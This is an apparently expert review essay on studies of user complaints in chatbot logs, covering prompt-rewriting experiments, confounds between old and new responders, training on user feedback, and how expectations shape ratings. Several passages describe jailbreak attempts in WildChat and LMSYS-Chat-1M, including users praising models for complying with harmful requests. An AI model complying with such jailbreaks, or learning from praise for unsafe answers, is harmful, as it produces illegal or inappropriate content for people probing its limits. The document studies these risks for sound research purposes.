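For the same 100 conversations, the raters also learned which prompt was the rewrite and scored how well it kept the original intent, from 1 (not at all) to 3 (exactly). The average score was 2.5 or 3 for 74% of the rewrites, 2 for 21%, and below 2 for 5%. So about a quarter of the rewrites changed the user's request to some degree.

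Rewrites tended to change the prompt's intent when they added information. When the rewriter only tidied a prompt's structure or made it more concise, it usually kept the intent. In software conversations, the rewrites that scored poorly were often meant to make the request more specific or state its goal. This is a problem for the method because fixing an underspecified prompt requires adding information, which the rewriter often has to invent.

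The rewriter had to list any assumptions it made. Those behind losing answers included that the user had Excel 2016 and that the user wanted results in a DataFrame, a table format used in Python. The raters found possible assumptions in 74 of the 100 conversations and considered them very plausible in 65% of those.

Rewrites with more plausible assumptions didn't clearly win more often. If rewriting works by recovering what the user meant, better guesses should produce better answers. The sample may be too small to show this link, but the result is also consistent with many of the wins coming from the chatbot rather than the rewrite. Sarkar and colleagues suggest that early in a conversation a model should ask the user a question instead of guessing.

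### Where rewriting made things worse

The team describes two common failures among GPT-4o's losses. In one, the rewriter carried out the user's instruction instead of rewriting it. For example, when a prompt began with "modify:" followed by some text, it modified the text. Better instructions for the rewriter might fix this.

The other kind involved jailbreaks, prompts meant to get a model past its safety rules. In the software conversations, some users asked for code to do something illegal, such as extracting secret keys from a website. In the writing conversations, users mainly asked for explicit or inappropriate content. Zhao and colleagues counted nearly 10,000 uses in WildChat of just seven jailbreak prompts that circulate online, though the filter for toxic conversations probably removed many of them from this study.

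The rewriter often made explicit requests more acceptable and completely changed their intent. It rewrote one writing prompt on the assumption that the user wanted the story to be "interesting or humorous, rather than inappropriate". Most of the rewrites that scored poorly on intent came from the writing group.

The scoring method is unreliable in these cases. If the original chatbot had correctly refused, a cheerful story written for the cleaned-up prompt might count as a win, although the user had asked for something else. The same story might count as a loss if the original chatbot had complied, even though refusing or redirecting was right. Neither result shows whether the prompt was badly worded. None of the rewrites helped a jailbreak succeed, but Sarkar and colleagues warn that a rewriter could pass one on.

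### The responder changed along with the prompt

The study's notation uses the same symbol for the chatbot that wrote the logged answer and the one that writes the new answer, but the experiment used different models. Zhao and colleagues built WildChat with six versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. About 90% of the conversations used versions from 2023, and the rest used versions from January 2024. About three quarters of all conversations used GPT-3.5.

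None of the WildChat conversations could have used GPT-4o, whose earliest version dates from 13 May 2024, after the collection ended. WildChat didn't use the Llama or Ministral models either. Every comparison in the study is therefore between a rewritten prompt answered by one model and an original prompt answered by a different model.

This could explain much of the pattern in the win rates. GPT-4o wins most often and the small models lose more often than they win, roughly as one would expect if the models had answered the original prompts and the judge had picked the stronger chatbot. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini's answers to unrewritten WildChat prompts beat the logged answers about 90% of the time after complaints, although their judge was a reward model.

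### A two-by-two design

To separate the effects of the two changes, researchers can test each version of the prompt with each responder. The table shows the four combinations, with invented quality scores out of 10 for two hypothetical cases.

| Prompt | Responder | In the study? | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Old | Yes, from the log | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Original | New | No | 7.0 | 5.4 |
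| Rewritten | Old | No | 5.2 | 6.5 |
| Rewritten | New | Yes | 7.3 | 7.3 |

Write Q(prompt, responder) for the average quality in one cell. The effects are then:

prompt effect = Q(rewritten, new) − Q(original, new)

responder effect = Q(original, new) − Q(original, old)

The effects of rewriting and the new responder add up to Q(rewritten, new) − Q(original, old), the comparison Sarkar and colleagues made. The total is 2.3 points in both worlds. In World A, rewriting contributes 0.3 and the new responder 2.0. In World B, rewriting contributes 1.9 and the new responder 0.4. A developer in World A should upgrade the model and might skip the rewriter, but the study's two cells have the same values in both worlds.

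Win rates can't be subtracted in this way because each one describes a comparison between two answers. A study that uses win rates should have the same responder answer both versions of the prompt and ask the judge to compare the two answers. The judge should see only the user's original prompt, because seeing the rewritten prompt could bias the judge toward the answer written for it.

*Black-Box Prompt Optimization* (2023) uses GPT-4 to compare the same model's responses to original and rewritten prompts. Responses to the rewritten prompts won more often for every model and dataset tested, by about 60 to 40 and sometimes 70 to 30. So rewriting prompts can help even when the model stays the same, at least with the models of 2023.

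The benefit may be smaller for stronger models. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Black-Box Prompt Optimization as the Scale of LLMs* (2025), optimising prompts improved average results by only about 1% to 2% on DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. However, those tests used benchmark instructions that were already fairly clear, such as "Please summarize the main context", and left much less to fix than a prompt like "Ruleta Casino".

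### What the full design found for images

In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024), Jahani, Manning and colleagues tested all four combinations of an older and a newer image model with the prompts written for each. They randomly assigned 1,893 people to an image model and gave each at least ten attempts to reproduce a target picture. They then ran the prompts written for the older DALL-E 2 on the newer DALL-E 3, and vice versa. The people using DALL-E 3 had adapted their prompts to it, so their prompts correspond to the rewrites.

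Images made by DALL-E 3 users scored 0.0164 higher on a software measure of similarity to the target than images made by DALL-E 2 users. Running the DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 3 produced a gain of 0.0084, or 51% of the total. DALL-E 3 users' adapted prompts accounted for nearly all the rest. Comparing only the two end points, as Sarkar and colleagues did, would not have separated the effect of the model from the effect of the prompts.

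The adapted prompts barely helped on DALL-E 2, the older model, raising similarity by 0.0020, which could easily be chance. The prompt effect is therefore about 12% of the total gain when measured on DALL-E 2 and about 48% when measured on DALL-E 3. A prompt effect is only meaningful if the researcher says which model it applies to. Someone deciding whether to add a prompt rewriter to a current product needs the effect on the current model.

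Jahani and colleagues also tested a third group, in which GPT-4 silently rewrote each prompt before DALL-E 3 received it. This cut DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2 by 58%. GPT-4 often added unwanted details or subtly changed the meaning. Such changes matter more when the task is to copy a picture than they would in most chat requests, but the failure resembles the changes of intent in Sarkar's study.

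### Running the missing cells now

Jahani and colleagues generated new images for all four cells to guard against changes in the models over time. A chat study should also regenerate the old model's answers to the original prompts. The logged answers are in the sample because users complained about them, so they probably include some unlucky attempts, and the old model might do better on a second try with the same prompt.

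For WildChat, that is no longer possible through the usual route. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists shutdown dates between September 2024 and October 2026 for all six model versions that answered WildChat's users. OpenAI currently plans to shut down the remaining versions of GPT-4o on 14 January 2027, including the study's judge and its best responder.

Researchers can measure the prompt effect on a new model without running the old ones, by giving the original and rewritten prompts to any current model and comparing the answers. To fill all four cells, they could use LMSYS-Chat-1M instead, because anyone can still run Vicuna-13B, the most common model in that log.

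### Satisfied users and live tests

Even the full two-by-two design wouldn't show that unclear prompts caused the complaints. Sarkar and colleagues kept only conversations with a dissatisfied turn and rewrote only the prompts that came before one, so they had no comparison with prompts that led to satisfied or neutral turns. If rewriting helped those prompts just as much, the benefit would be general and have little to do with users' dissatisfaction. If it helped them less, that would support the idea that the prompts before complaints were unusually poor, though good answers also leave less room for improvement.

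A comparison group would also show whether rewriting harms requests that already worked. A deployed rewriter would process every message, so it could make responses worse for users who never complained by changing what they asked for.

Sarkar and colleagues say a live A/B test would be ideal but was beyond the scope of their work. They had no access to the original users and no record of what those users really wanted. They also note that preferences about tone and length are subjective and that judging code properly requires experts or a way to run it.

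In such a test, both groups of users would have the same chatbot, but only one group would get the rewriter. This would measure the prompt effect on real requests, including those that would never have drawn a complaint. The company would still need to check the answers as well as the complaints, because a rewriter that turned disallowed requests into harmless ones could change the number of complaints about refusals without making any prompt clearer.

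## Answering the same prompts again without rewriting them

Liu and colleagues had a new model answer the users' original prompts, which Sarkar and colleagues did not do. This was part of a larger study of why users complain and whether developers can train models on the complaints. Liu and colleagues first checked whether poor prompts or refusals could explain the complaints.

### Prompts and refusals before complaints

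The team used their automatic detector to draw three groups of 1,000 prompts from each public log: those whose answers drew complaints, those whose answers drew praise, and random prompts. They scored the prompts on seven criteria from BenchBuilder, a tool that selects challenging prompts for benchmarks. The table shows the scores for two criteria and the average across all seven.

| Log | Prompts | Specificity | Creativity | Average |
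|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Random | 0.312 | 0.210 | 0.311 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Before complaints | 0.222 | 0.166 | 0.231 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Before praise | 0.124 | 0.210 | 0.181 |
| WildChat | Random | 0.242 | 0.236 | 0.314 |
| WildChat | Before complaints | 0.240 | 0.254 | 0.317 |
| WildChat | Before praise | 0.168 | 0.546 | 0.331 |

In LMSYS-Chat-1M, prompts before complaints scored about a quarter lower than random ones, a gap the team calls slight. Prompts before praise scored lower still, so vague prompts in that dataset seem to be associated with feedback of any kind. In WildChat, prompts before complaints scored no lower than random ones.

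These scores are a poor test of whether a prompt is underspecified. Most of the criteria measure difficulty, such as whether a prompt requires problem solving or expert knowledge. "What is the capital of Australia?" would score low, although it leaves nothing out. The specificity criterion is more relevant, but a long and specific coding request can still omit the one requirement the user cares about.

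To count refusals, the team converted 1,000 responses from each group to embeddings (lists of numbers that are close together when texts are similar) and looked for clusters of refusals. Refusals made up about 2.5% of responses in LMSYS-Chat-1M and under 1% in WildChat, and were no more common before complaints than elsewhere.

These samples are too small and contain too many mislabeled turns to rule out a difference. In the team's own test on whole conversations, only about 30% of the turns that the detector labeled negative were actually negative, so a group of 1,000 "complaints" may contain just 300 real ones. Suppose that refusals make up 3% of responses before real complaints and 1% elsewhere. The refusal rate in the complaint group would then be 0.3 × 3% + 0.7 × 1% = 1.6%, or 16 refusals against 10 in the comparison group. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in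 four, so the study could easily miss a threefold difference. The same dilution could hide a difference in prompt quality in WildChat.

Still, refusals probably don't explain most complaints in these logs. Even if each of the roughly 25 refusals in the LMSYS-Chat-1M complaint group came just before one of the 300 real complaints, refusals would account for only about 8% of those complaints. Peng and colleagues found only about 572 unjustified complaints about valid refusals while building a WildChat dataset of about 186,000 examples. Both counts could be low, because clustering may miss a partial refusal that reads much like an ordinary answer on the same topic, and users who leave after a refusal don't send a complaint. In other data, refusals also affect users' reactions much more.

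Liu and colleagues conclude that most negative feedback results from an unsatisfying answer. They reached this conclusion mainly by ruling out other causes, but they didn't test for unfounded expectations, users' factual mistakes or requirements that users mentioned late.

### Praise for unsafe answers

The team also measured the prompts' toxicity with Perspective API, an automatic scoring service. In both logs, prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones. The researchers read examples and found users praising the model for not refusing inappropriate requests. Many of the praised prompts in LMSYS-Chat-1M were jailbreak attempts, in which users praised the model to encourage it to continue a harmful task.

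A developer who trains a model to repeat praised answers would therefore train it to comply with some jailbreaks. The study doesn't show how many, because the team gives no count of these cases and only about 26% of the detector's positive labels were correct.

### A newer model and the old prompts

For the regeneration test, the team gave GPT-4o mini each original prompt without the old answer or the complaint. A reward model then scored the old and new answers, and the answer with the higher score won. The team scored each answer once using only the prompt and the answer, RM(uᵢ, a), and once with the complaint included, RM(uᵢ, uᵢ₊₁, a). The table shows how often the first answer in each comparison won under each scoring method.

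| Comparison | LMSYS-Chat-1M, with | LMSYS-Chat-1M, without | WildChat, with | WildChat, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New answer against old, random prompts | – | 88% | – | 88% |
| New answer against old, after complaints | 81% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
| New answer using the complaint against old | 89% | 61% | 84% | 46% |
| New answer using the complaint against new answer without it | 48% | 19% | 44% | 9% |

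In the second row, a newer model won 86% to 90% of comparisons with the prompt unchanged, so a better answer to a rewritten prompt may not be due to the rewriting. Sarkar and colleagues report that new answers to rewritten prompts won about 80% of the time, but the newer model could account for all of that.

The result doesn't show that rewriting does harm, though. The 90% for WildChat isn't directly comparable with the 69% to 80% that GPT-4o mini won in Sarkar's study, even though the model and the log are the same. Sarkar used GPT-4o as the judge and gave it the earlier conversation, while Liu used a small reward model without that context. Sarkar's sample was also mostly about software. The LMSYS-Chat-1M figure partly reflects how weak the old answers were, since about half came from Vicuna-13B.

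Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, compared Liu's reward model with a human annotator while testing models they had trained. For their two smallest models, the reward model's choices gave win rates of 48% and 60%, while the human's gave 69% and 81.5%. For a larger model with 7 billion parameters, the rates were much closer, at 72% and 77%. This is somewhat reassuring about the reward model's reliability on answers from Vicuna-13B, which is larger still.

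If complaints tended to follow unusually bad answers, the newer model should have beaten the old answer more often after complaints than on random prompts. Its win rate was 86% after complaints and 88% on random prompts in one log, and 90% and 88% in the other, differences small enough to be chance. These results don't support the team's conclusion that complaints follow unsatisfying answers, but they are only weak evidence against it. Only about 30% of the complaint group were real complaints, so even if the newer model had won after all of those and 88% of the time on the rest, its win rate for the group would have been only about 92% (0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 88%).

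### Giving the new model the complaint

The team also had GPT-4o mini write answers from the prompt, the old answer and the complaint. These lost slightly more often than they won against its answers from the prompt alone, even when the reward model was given the complaint. When the reward model wasn't given the complaint, they won only 19% and 9% of the time.

This comparison changes two things at once, because the model was given both the complaint and a weak old answer, which it may have followed too closely. In 2026, Don-Yehiya and colleagues avoided this problem by having each model revise the old answer both with and without the complaint. They used 1,000 real complaints that a filter had selected as useful to anyone asking the same question. The stronger of their two models resolved the issue in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it. For the weaker model, the figures were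 53% and 26%.

A judge model nevertheless preferred the revisions the stronger model made without the complaint, by 55% to 33%. When only the revision made with the complaint resolved the issue, the judge chose it just 34% of the time. The researchers' explanation is that models without feedback tend to polish style, which judges reward, and that a judge often misses errors that a similar model couldn't fix unaided. If so, Liu's results may understate the value of complaints.

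The evidence from real complaints is weak, though. An automatic check judged whether each revision had resolved the issue, and it agreed poorly with human reviewers (a kappa of 0.24). The check also covered whether the revision did what the user wanted, which favors a revision whose writer had read the complaint. The evidence from planted errors is stronger, with a kappa of 0.81. For those errors, feedback explaining the fix raised the stronger model's success rate from 86.3% to 95.6%, while feedback that only marked the answer as wrong added about 3 points.

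Liu's result also can't be due only to the judge not seeing the complaint. The reward model's input included the complaint in half of the comparisons, and the model still showed no preference for the answers that used it.

### Training on complained-about conversations

Complaints might still be useful for training if they identify requests that a model handles badly. Liu and colleagues tested this by training two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, each on GPT-4o mini's answers to 20,000 prompts. They used either random prompts or prompts that had drawn complaints. In a third version, they used prompts that had drawn complaints, with answers that also took the complaints into account.

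The tests used MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, and 500 questions from WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users. GPT-4 did the scoring. The figures are averages over five training runs, except for the scores before training.

| Test and model | Log | Before training | Random prompts | Complaint prompts | Complaint prompts, answers using the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
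| MT-Bench, Vicuna | LMSYS-Chat-1M | 6.09 | 6.37 | 6.53 | 6.68 |
| MT-Bench, Vicuna | WildChat | 6.09 | 6.19 | 6.38 | 6.86 |
| MT-Bench, Mistral | LMSYS-Chat-1M | 3.09 | 6.02 | 5.87 | 5.86 |
| MT-Bench, Mistral | WildChat | 3.09 | 5.96 | 5.77 | 6.32 |
| WildBench, Vicuna | LMSYS-Chat-1M | 26.0 | 28.9 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| WildBench, Vicuna | WildChat | 26.0 | 28.7 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildBench, Mistral | LMSYS-Chat-1M | −19.0 | 49.0 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
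| WildBench, Mistral | WildChat | −19.0 | 56.2 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

On MT-Bench, choosing prompts that had drawn complaints helped Vicuna and hurt Mistral. The paper states that it helped in three of the four settings, but the results show this in only two. On WildBench, it never beat choosing prompts at random. Most of the differences there are negligible, and the only statistically significant one is Mistral's loss of 4.5 points with WildChat data.

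Answers that used the complaint did better than random prompts in three of the four MT-Bench settings but worse in all four on WildBench, by up to 24 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes follows them less closely. If one user objects that a birthday message is too long, for example, and the developer trains the model to answer the original request with a shorter one, the next user who asks for a birthday message may get a short one when they wanted four stanzas.

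The team also tried KTO, a training method that makes answers that drew praise more likely and answers that drew complaints less likely. Vicuna's WildBench score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 with one log and to 24.3 with the other. Mistral improved in most settings, but much less than it did when trained on GPT-4o mini's answers.

The 2024 study by Don-Yehiya and colleagues is more favorable to user feedback. They trained Mistral-7B on about 8,000 answers that users had praised in LMSYS-Chat-1M, and GPT-4 preferred the trained model to the original 78% of the time. Adding answers that users had complained about, using KTO, raised this to 79%. But training on the same number of random chats reached 75%, so most of the gain probably came from teaching a model with no chat training how to hold a conversation. The feedback itself added only 3 or 4 points, so the two studies disagree less than their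 titles suggest.

### Later work on the dispute

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to prefer answers revised using users' feedback over the originals. They compared this with training on answers rewritten from scratch. A judge model, predicting each user's preference, chose the feedback-trained version over logged ChatGPT answers 52.0% of the time, against 46.3% for the other version. On two standard tests, the feedback-trained version led by only 0.5 and 1.2 points. Feedback therefore seems to have taught the model more about individual tastes than about general quality.

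The method also depended heavily on filtering. Jin and colleagues used reward models to discard low-quality examples, including revisions that scored below the original answer. Training raised scores by 23.4 points on the user-based test and 17.7 on the standard ones with the filter, but by only 2.5 and 3.3 points without it. Much of what the model learned may therefore have come from the reward models' scores.

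The clearest evidence against Liu's training result comes from Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*. Their method needs neither a detector nor a stronger model's answers. It measures how the user's next message changes the probability that the model gives to each word of the earlier answer:

A = log P(word | conversation, next message) − log P(word | conversation)

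Training makes words with a positive A more likely and words with a negative A less likely. In one example, a user asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet and objects when the response is a full sentence. The extra words get a negative A. An unrelated next message barely changes the probabilities of the words in the response, so it has little effect on training.

The team trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, which were selected for feedback, and separately on 14,000 random WildChat conversations. All five test scores were higher with WildFeedback, by 0.5 to 2.2 points. On difficult math and coding prompts, the model's score rose from 14.0 to 15.5 after training on WildFeedback and fell to 13.4 after training on the random conversations. These differences are small, and a smaller Qwen model got worse on the same prompts even when trained on WildFeedback.

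This method doesn't check whether the user is right. If "Wrong, it's Sydney" makes the model less confident in "Canberra", training will reinforce the user's mistake. Kleine Buening and colleagues also warn that training on users' messages may reward answers that break the developer's policy, and that their method can't by itself distinguish harmless feedback from adversarial feedback.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, address the problem of applying one user's wishes to everyone. They have the model split each message into parts and sort them. If V(x) is the set of fully valid answers to request x, and V(x; c) is the subset that also satisfies part c, then:

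- c is a "Fix" if V(x; c) = V(x), meaning that every valid answer must satisfy it.
- c is a "Spec" if V(x; c) is smaller than V(x) but not empty, meaning that it is an optional preference.
- c is "Null" if it is unclear, unrelated or in conflict with the request.

A factual correction is a Fix, which changes the model's default behavior, while a wish for a kitchen analogy is a Spec, which trains a separate component to decide when a similar preference applies. Separating the two should help with the kind of damage Liu and colleagues saw on WildBench, though Li and colleagues tested the method on other benchmarks. Because the model sorts the feedback itself, it can reject a user's false correction only if it already has the correct information.

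Feedback may be more reliable when users can see whether the work succeeded. People who use a coding agent, for example, can run the code before they react. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team reports that training coding agents on user feedback improved scores on five internal benchmarks, including a gain of 13.3 points on one.

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) tested what happens when users can't check the outcome. Small models handled requests from simulated customers and trained each night on the attempts that seemed to have pleased them. In a customer-service test, customers saw the conversation but not whether the agent had completed the task. The system read their reactions correctly, yet 80% of the attempts it learned from were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. In a shopping test where customers knew the outcome, four of five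 models trained with the best version of the system performed nearly as well for two weeks as they did when trained on verified successes, but they later declined. Real customers may be less polite than simulated ones, but they can also react only to what they see.

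## One model described to its users as stronger or weaker than it is

Users' reactions to an answer depend partly on what they expected the assistant to be able to do. An advertisement, a leaderboard or a colleague's recommendation can change those expectations and make the same answer seem better or worse.

### Satisfaction as a gap

Expectation-disconfirmation theory, from consumer research, holds that satisfaction depends on the gap between what people expected and what they received. Richard Oliver proposed it in *A Cognitive Model of the Antecedents and Consequences of Satisfaction Decisions* (1980), supported by a field study of people who did and didn't get a flu inoculation. In 2001 Anol Bhattacherjee adapted the theory to explain why people keep using a piece of software. Shukla, Mishra and Dwivedi's review, *Expectation Confirmation Theory* (2023), describes satisfaction as rising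 when a product seems better than expected and falling when it seems worse.

Suppose two users ask for a birthday message and receive the same poem, which both consider a 6 out of 10. One had heard that chatbots write badly and expected a 4, while the other had just watched a launch video and expected a 9. The first replies "Oh nice, thanks!" and the second replies "Is that the best you can do?", which is a dissatisfied turn even though the poem is the same.

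High expectations can also raise satisfaction. Shukla and colleagues note that people may rely on what they expected when a complex technology is hard to evaluate, an effect known as assimilation. A simple formula can hold both effects:

S = a·E + b·(P − E) = b·P + (a − b)·E

Here S is satisfaction, E is what the user expected, P is how good the answer seemed, and a and b are positive weights. Overselling a product makes its users less satisfied if b is larger than a, and more satisfied if a is larger. The theory doesn't determine which weight is larger for chatbots.

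### How the experiment worked

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, gave 162 people in the US a chatbot and varied how they described it. Each participant first saw a landing page with a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. The page sometimes described a different model from the one the participant then used.

The team sorted three GPT models and three Claude models into tiers by their public rankings. The model described to each participant came from the same family as the one they actually used. Each cell in the table contains 18 people, nine per family.

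| Real model | Described as bottom tier | Described as middle tier | Described as top tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku) | Matched | Oversold | Oversold |
| Middle (GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku) | Undersold | Matched | Oversold |
| Top (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4) | Undersold | Undersold | Matched |

This gives 54 people in each condition. Two-thirds of the oversold participants had a bottom-tier model, and two-thirds of the undersold participants had a top-tier one, so a simple comparison of the two groups also compares weak models with strong ones.

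Everyone first tried to reproduce a target picture, then wrote a message applying for a sales job, and finally made funny phrases from sets of letters, such as "Cats Request Tuna Weekends" for CRTW. The team asked for at least five minutes of interaction on each task and offered $10 for the best entry.

The main measures were:

- **Impressions:** participants rated the model's usefulness and ease of use from 1 to 5, and its intelligence from 1 to 7, before and after the session.
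- **Confidence:** they rated their own ability to do each task with the chatbot, before and after it.
- **Expectations met:** after each task, they said whether the model fell short of, met or exceeded their expectations (scored 1, 2 or 3).
- **Behavior:** software recorded 17 measures for each task, including the number and length of messages.
- **Output quality:** GPT-5 scored each finished piece of work from 1 to 5 on four criteria.

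### First impressions and finished work

The descriptions changed what people expected. Before using the chatbot, participants in the oversold group rated its intelligence at 5.46 on average, compared with 5.33 in the matched group and 4.79 in the undersold group. The gap between the oversold and undersold groups was 0.66 standard deviations for intelligence (p = 0.0009) and 0.43 for usefulness and ease of use (p = 0.029). The team didn't correct its p-values for the number of tests. The intelligence result would remain significant after a standard correction for the six comparisons of first impressions, but the result for usefulness and ease of use would not.

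The quality of the finished work rose by 0.44 standard deviations with each step up in the real model's tier (p = 0.0006). It rose by only 0.14 with each step from undersold to matched to oversold, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.276). The better models helped with the job messages and the acronyms but made little difference to the pictures, probably because DALL-E 3 drew all of them.

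Morabito and colleagues conclude that the description didn't affect quality, but the study can't rule out a moderate effect. Because assignment was uneven, real tier and condition have a correlation of −0.67, which makes their effects hard to separate. The published figures are compatible with anything from a fall in quality of about 0.11 standard deviations per step to a rise of about 0.38.

The quality scores are also noisy. Three people rated 54 submissions from each task, and their ratings correlated with one another at 0.298 on average. GPT-5's scores correlated with the average of the three raters at 0.301, so the team says GPT-5 agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other. But an average of three ratings is more reliable than a single rating, so a fourth person as consistent as the others should correlate with that average at about 0.41. GPT-5 agreed well with the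 raters on the pictures (0.575) but poorly on the job messages (0.171) and acronyms (0.156).

Such a judge can still detect a difference between groups, but it is much less useful for comparing the quality of two participants' work. This limitation matters for the study's best-known result.

### Why impressions changed

After the session, participants who had been told the model was weaker than it is had a higher opinion of it than before, and those who had been told it was stronger had a lower one. The team regressed each person's change in opinion on three possible explanations, one at a time, so the standardized coefficients in the table are also correlations.

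| Possible explanation | Change in usefulness and ease of use | Change in perceived intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the finished work | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Change in the user's confidence | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Expectations met | 0.47 | 0.50 |

Neither correlation with quality is statistically significant, but the other four correlations are (p < 0.001). Morabito and colleagues conclude that users are "still rating the pitch, not the product".

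The noisy scores partly explain the low correlations with quality. Even before allowing for that noise, a sample of 162 is too small to rule out a correlation of about 0.26 between quality and perceived intelligence. The judge also scored only the final submission, so a participant who got ten useless answers before one good joke could receive a high score and still think less of the model.

The correlations with expectations met don't isolate the effect of the description either. Users can say that a model exceeded their expectations because they expected little or because it was very good. This rating corresponds to P − E in the formula above, so it includes perceived performance. The change in impressions is also a later judgment minus an earlier one, so the two measures overlap. The team argues that they remain distinct because participants gave them at different times and on different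 scales. Despite the overlap, expectations met accounts for only 22% to 25% of the variation in how impressions changed.

Other studies find smaller effects. *Trapped by Expectations* (2025) studied people searching for information with a chatbot and found that satisfaction correlated at only 0.169 with the share of prompts whose answers exceeded expectations, and at −0.143 with the share whose answers fell short.

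*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) compared the effect of a label with the effect of the text. The researchers had 500 people rate advice written by a language model or a person, and told them, truly or falsely, which it was. Text from the model scored 0.53 standard deviations higher for quality than text by people, whatever its label. An AI label lowered the quality rating by 0.26 standard deviations, about half the size of that difference.

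Morabito and colleagues also say that the gap between the groups' impressions narrowed with use but didn't close. If so, oversold users would still think better of the model than undersold users, even after it had disappointed them. However, the paper reports no test of the difference in final ratings, and its chart shows only how much the ratings changed. The groups could have ended with the same rating. If oversold users started at 5.5, undersold users started at 4.8, and both ended at 5.1, their ratings would change in opposite directions, as the study found, but the description would have no lasting effect. The experiment also took place in one session, so it can't show what happens after weeks of use.

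### What more messages mean

On the acronym task, participants who were told the model was stronger than it is sent the most messages, wrote the shortest ones and left the least time between them. Those who were told it was weaker sent fewer, longer messages. The researchers interpret the first group's behavior as repeated attempts to get an answer the model wasn't giving.

A language model also classified each message as directive or collaborative. Examples of directive messages include "Try again" and "Something funnier", which would probably count as dissatisfied under WildFeedback's Revision label. A collaborative message builds on the last answer, for example by asking the model to keep an animal theme but make it funnier. Participants told that the model was weaker than it is wrote more collaborative messages on the acronym task. The classifications are rough, since they agreed with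 human labels at a kappa of only 0.27.

If high expectations make people ask again, a count of repeated requests measures expectations as well as quality. A company that launched a bold advertising campaign could see more requests for revision the next day without changing its model.

The study fits this account but doesn't establish it. Most oversold participants were using a weaker model, which produced worse acronyms, so they may have asked again simply because the answers were bad. They may also have had more time to do so. The recorded gap between messages includes the model's response time, and GPT-5 is usually slower than GPT-3.5, so people with the faster model could fit more messages into the five-minute minimum.

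Participants' ratings don't clearly support the expectation account either. If overselling had caused the extra messages by disappointing people, the oversold group should have given the lowest scores for expectations met. On the acronym task, they averaged 2.06, slightly above the 1.98 of people given an accurate description. Undersold participants averaged the highest, at 2.37.

The data could provide a better test. Of the 54 people who used a bottom-tier model, 18 knew its true tier and 36 believed it was better. If those 36 sent more messages, the model's weakness couldn't explain the difference. The paper doesn't report this comparison.

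The effect also appeared mainly in the acronym task. Differences in behavior were weak and inconsistent for the pictures and modest for the job messages. Perhaps expectations matter most in open-ended work, which has no single correct answer. But the acronym task always came last, so it is impossible to tell whether the type of task mattered or the differences grew as the session went on. The team also recorded 17 behavioral measures on each of three tasks, and some of those 51 comparisons would look striking by chance.

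An earlier experiment gives better evidence that beliefs change how people write to a chatbot. Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues told participants that a mental health chatbot was caring, that it was manipulative or that it had no motives. All three groups used the same chatbot, as Axios' *Placebo effect shapes how we see AI* (2023) reports, but most people who expected it to be caring said afterwards that it was. Pataranutaporn told Scientific American that people who believed the chatbot was caring became more positive toward it, which made its replies more positive too. This didn't happen with ELIZA, a simple chatbot that follows fixed rules. A user's expectations can therefore change a chatbot's later answers as well as the user's opinion of them.

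### What people believe chatbots can do

Few users see a landing page as explicit as the one in the experiment, but less direct messages also shape beliefs. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 470 people to watch either no video or one of three short videos presenting language models as machines, tools or companions. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they thought language models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things or having intentions.

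People who saw the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, against 2.40 for everyone else. The difference is small, but the video lasted less than five minutes. A second study with 604 people replicated the result and also tested whether participants relied on a model's answers to factual questions. The videos didn't change how much they relied on it overall, but those who saw the machine video relied on it less when its answers were inconsistent.

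A user who wrongly believes a chatbot remembers past conversations might ask it to continue last week's, then complain when it can't. Chen and colleagues didn't measure complaints, though, and their results show that people can change their beliefs about a system without changing how they use it.

Users' expectations also depend on the brand. YouGov (2026) asked US users of generative AI which brands provide accurate information, then subtracted the share who called a brand inaccurate from the share who called it accurate. ChatGPT scored 30.3, Gemini 25.3, Claude 14.4 and Apple's voice assistant Siri 14.2. Respondents with no opinion pull a brand's score toward zero, so these figures partly measure how well people know each brand.

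Unmet expectations can also be reasonable. *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations* (2026) tested whether models could predict what users said they wanted from an answer. Users expressed 2.91 expectations on average. Even when allowed many more guesses than that, the best model covered only about 40% of users' expectations. When a user says "that's not what I expected", the user may have expected too much, or the assistant may have failed to infer an ordinary wish.

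### Do blind votes remove expectations?

Morabito and colleagues apply their findings to public leaderboards, arguing that the preference data behind them measure "expectation management at least as much as the model itself". But their participants rated only one model, after seeing a name and a description. Voters on Chatbot Arena, the best-known leaderboard, compare answers from two models without seeing either name. The site also discards votes from conversations in which a model reveals its identity, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025).

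In a blind comparison, the voter has no reason to expect more from one answer than from the other. Using the earlier formula, the difference in satisfaction between answers 1 and 2 is:

S₁ − S₂ = b·(P₁ − P₂) + (a − b)·(E₁ − E₂)

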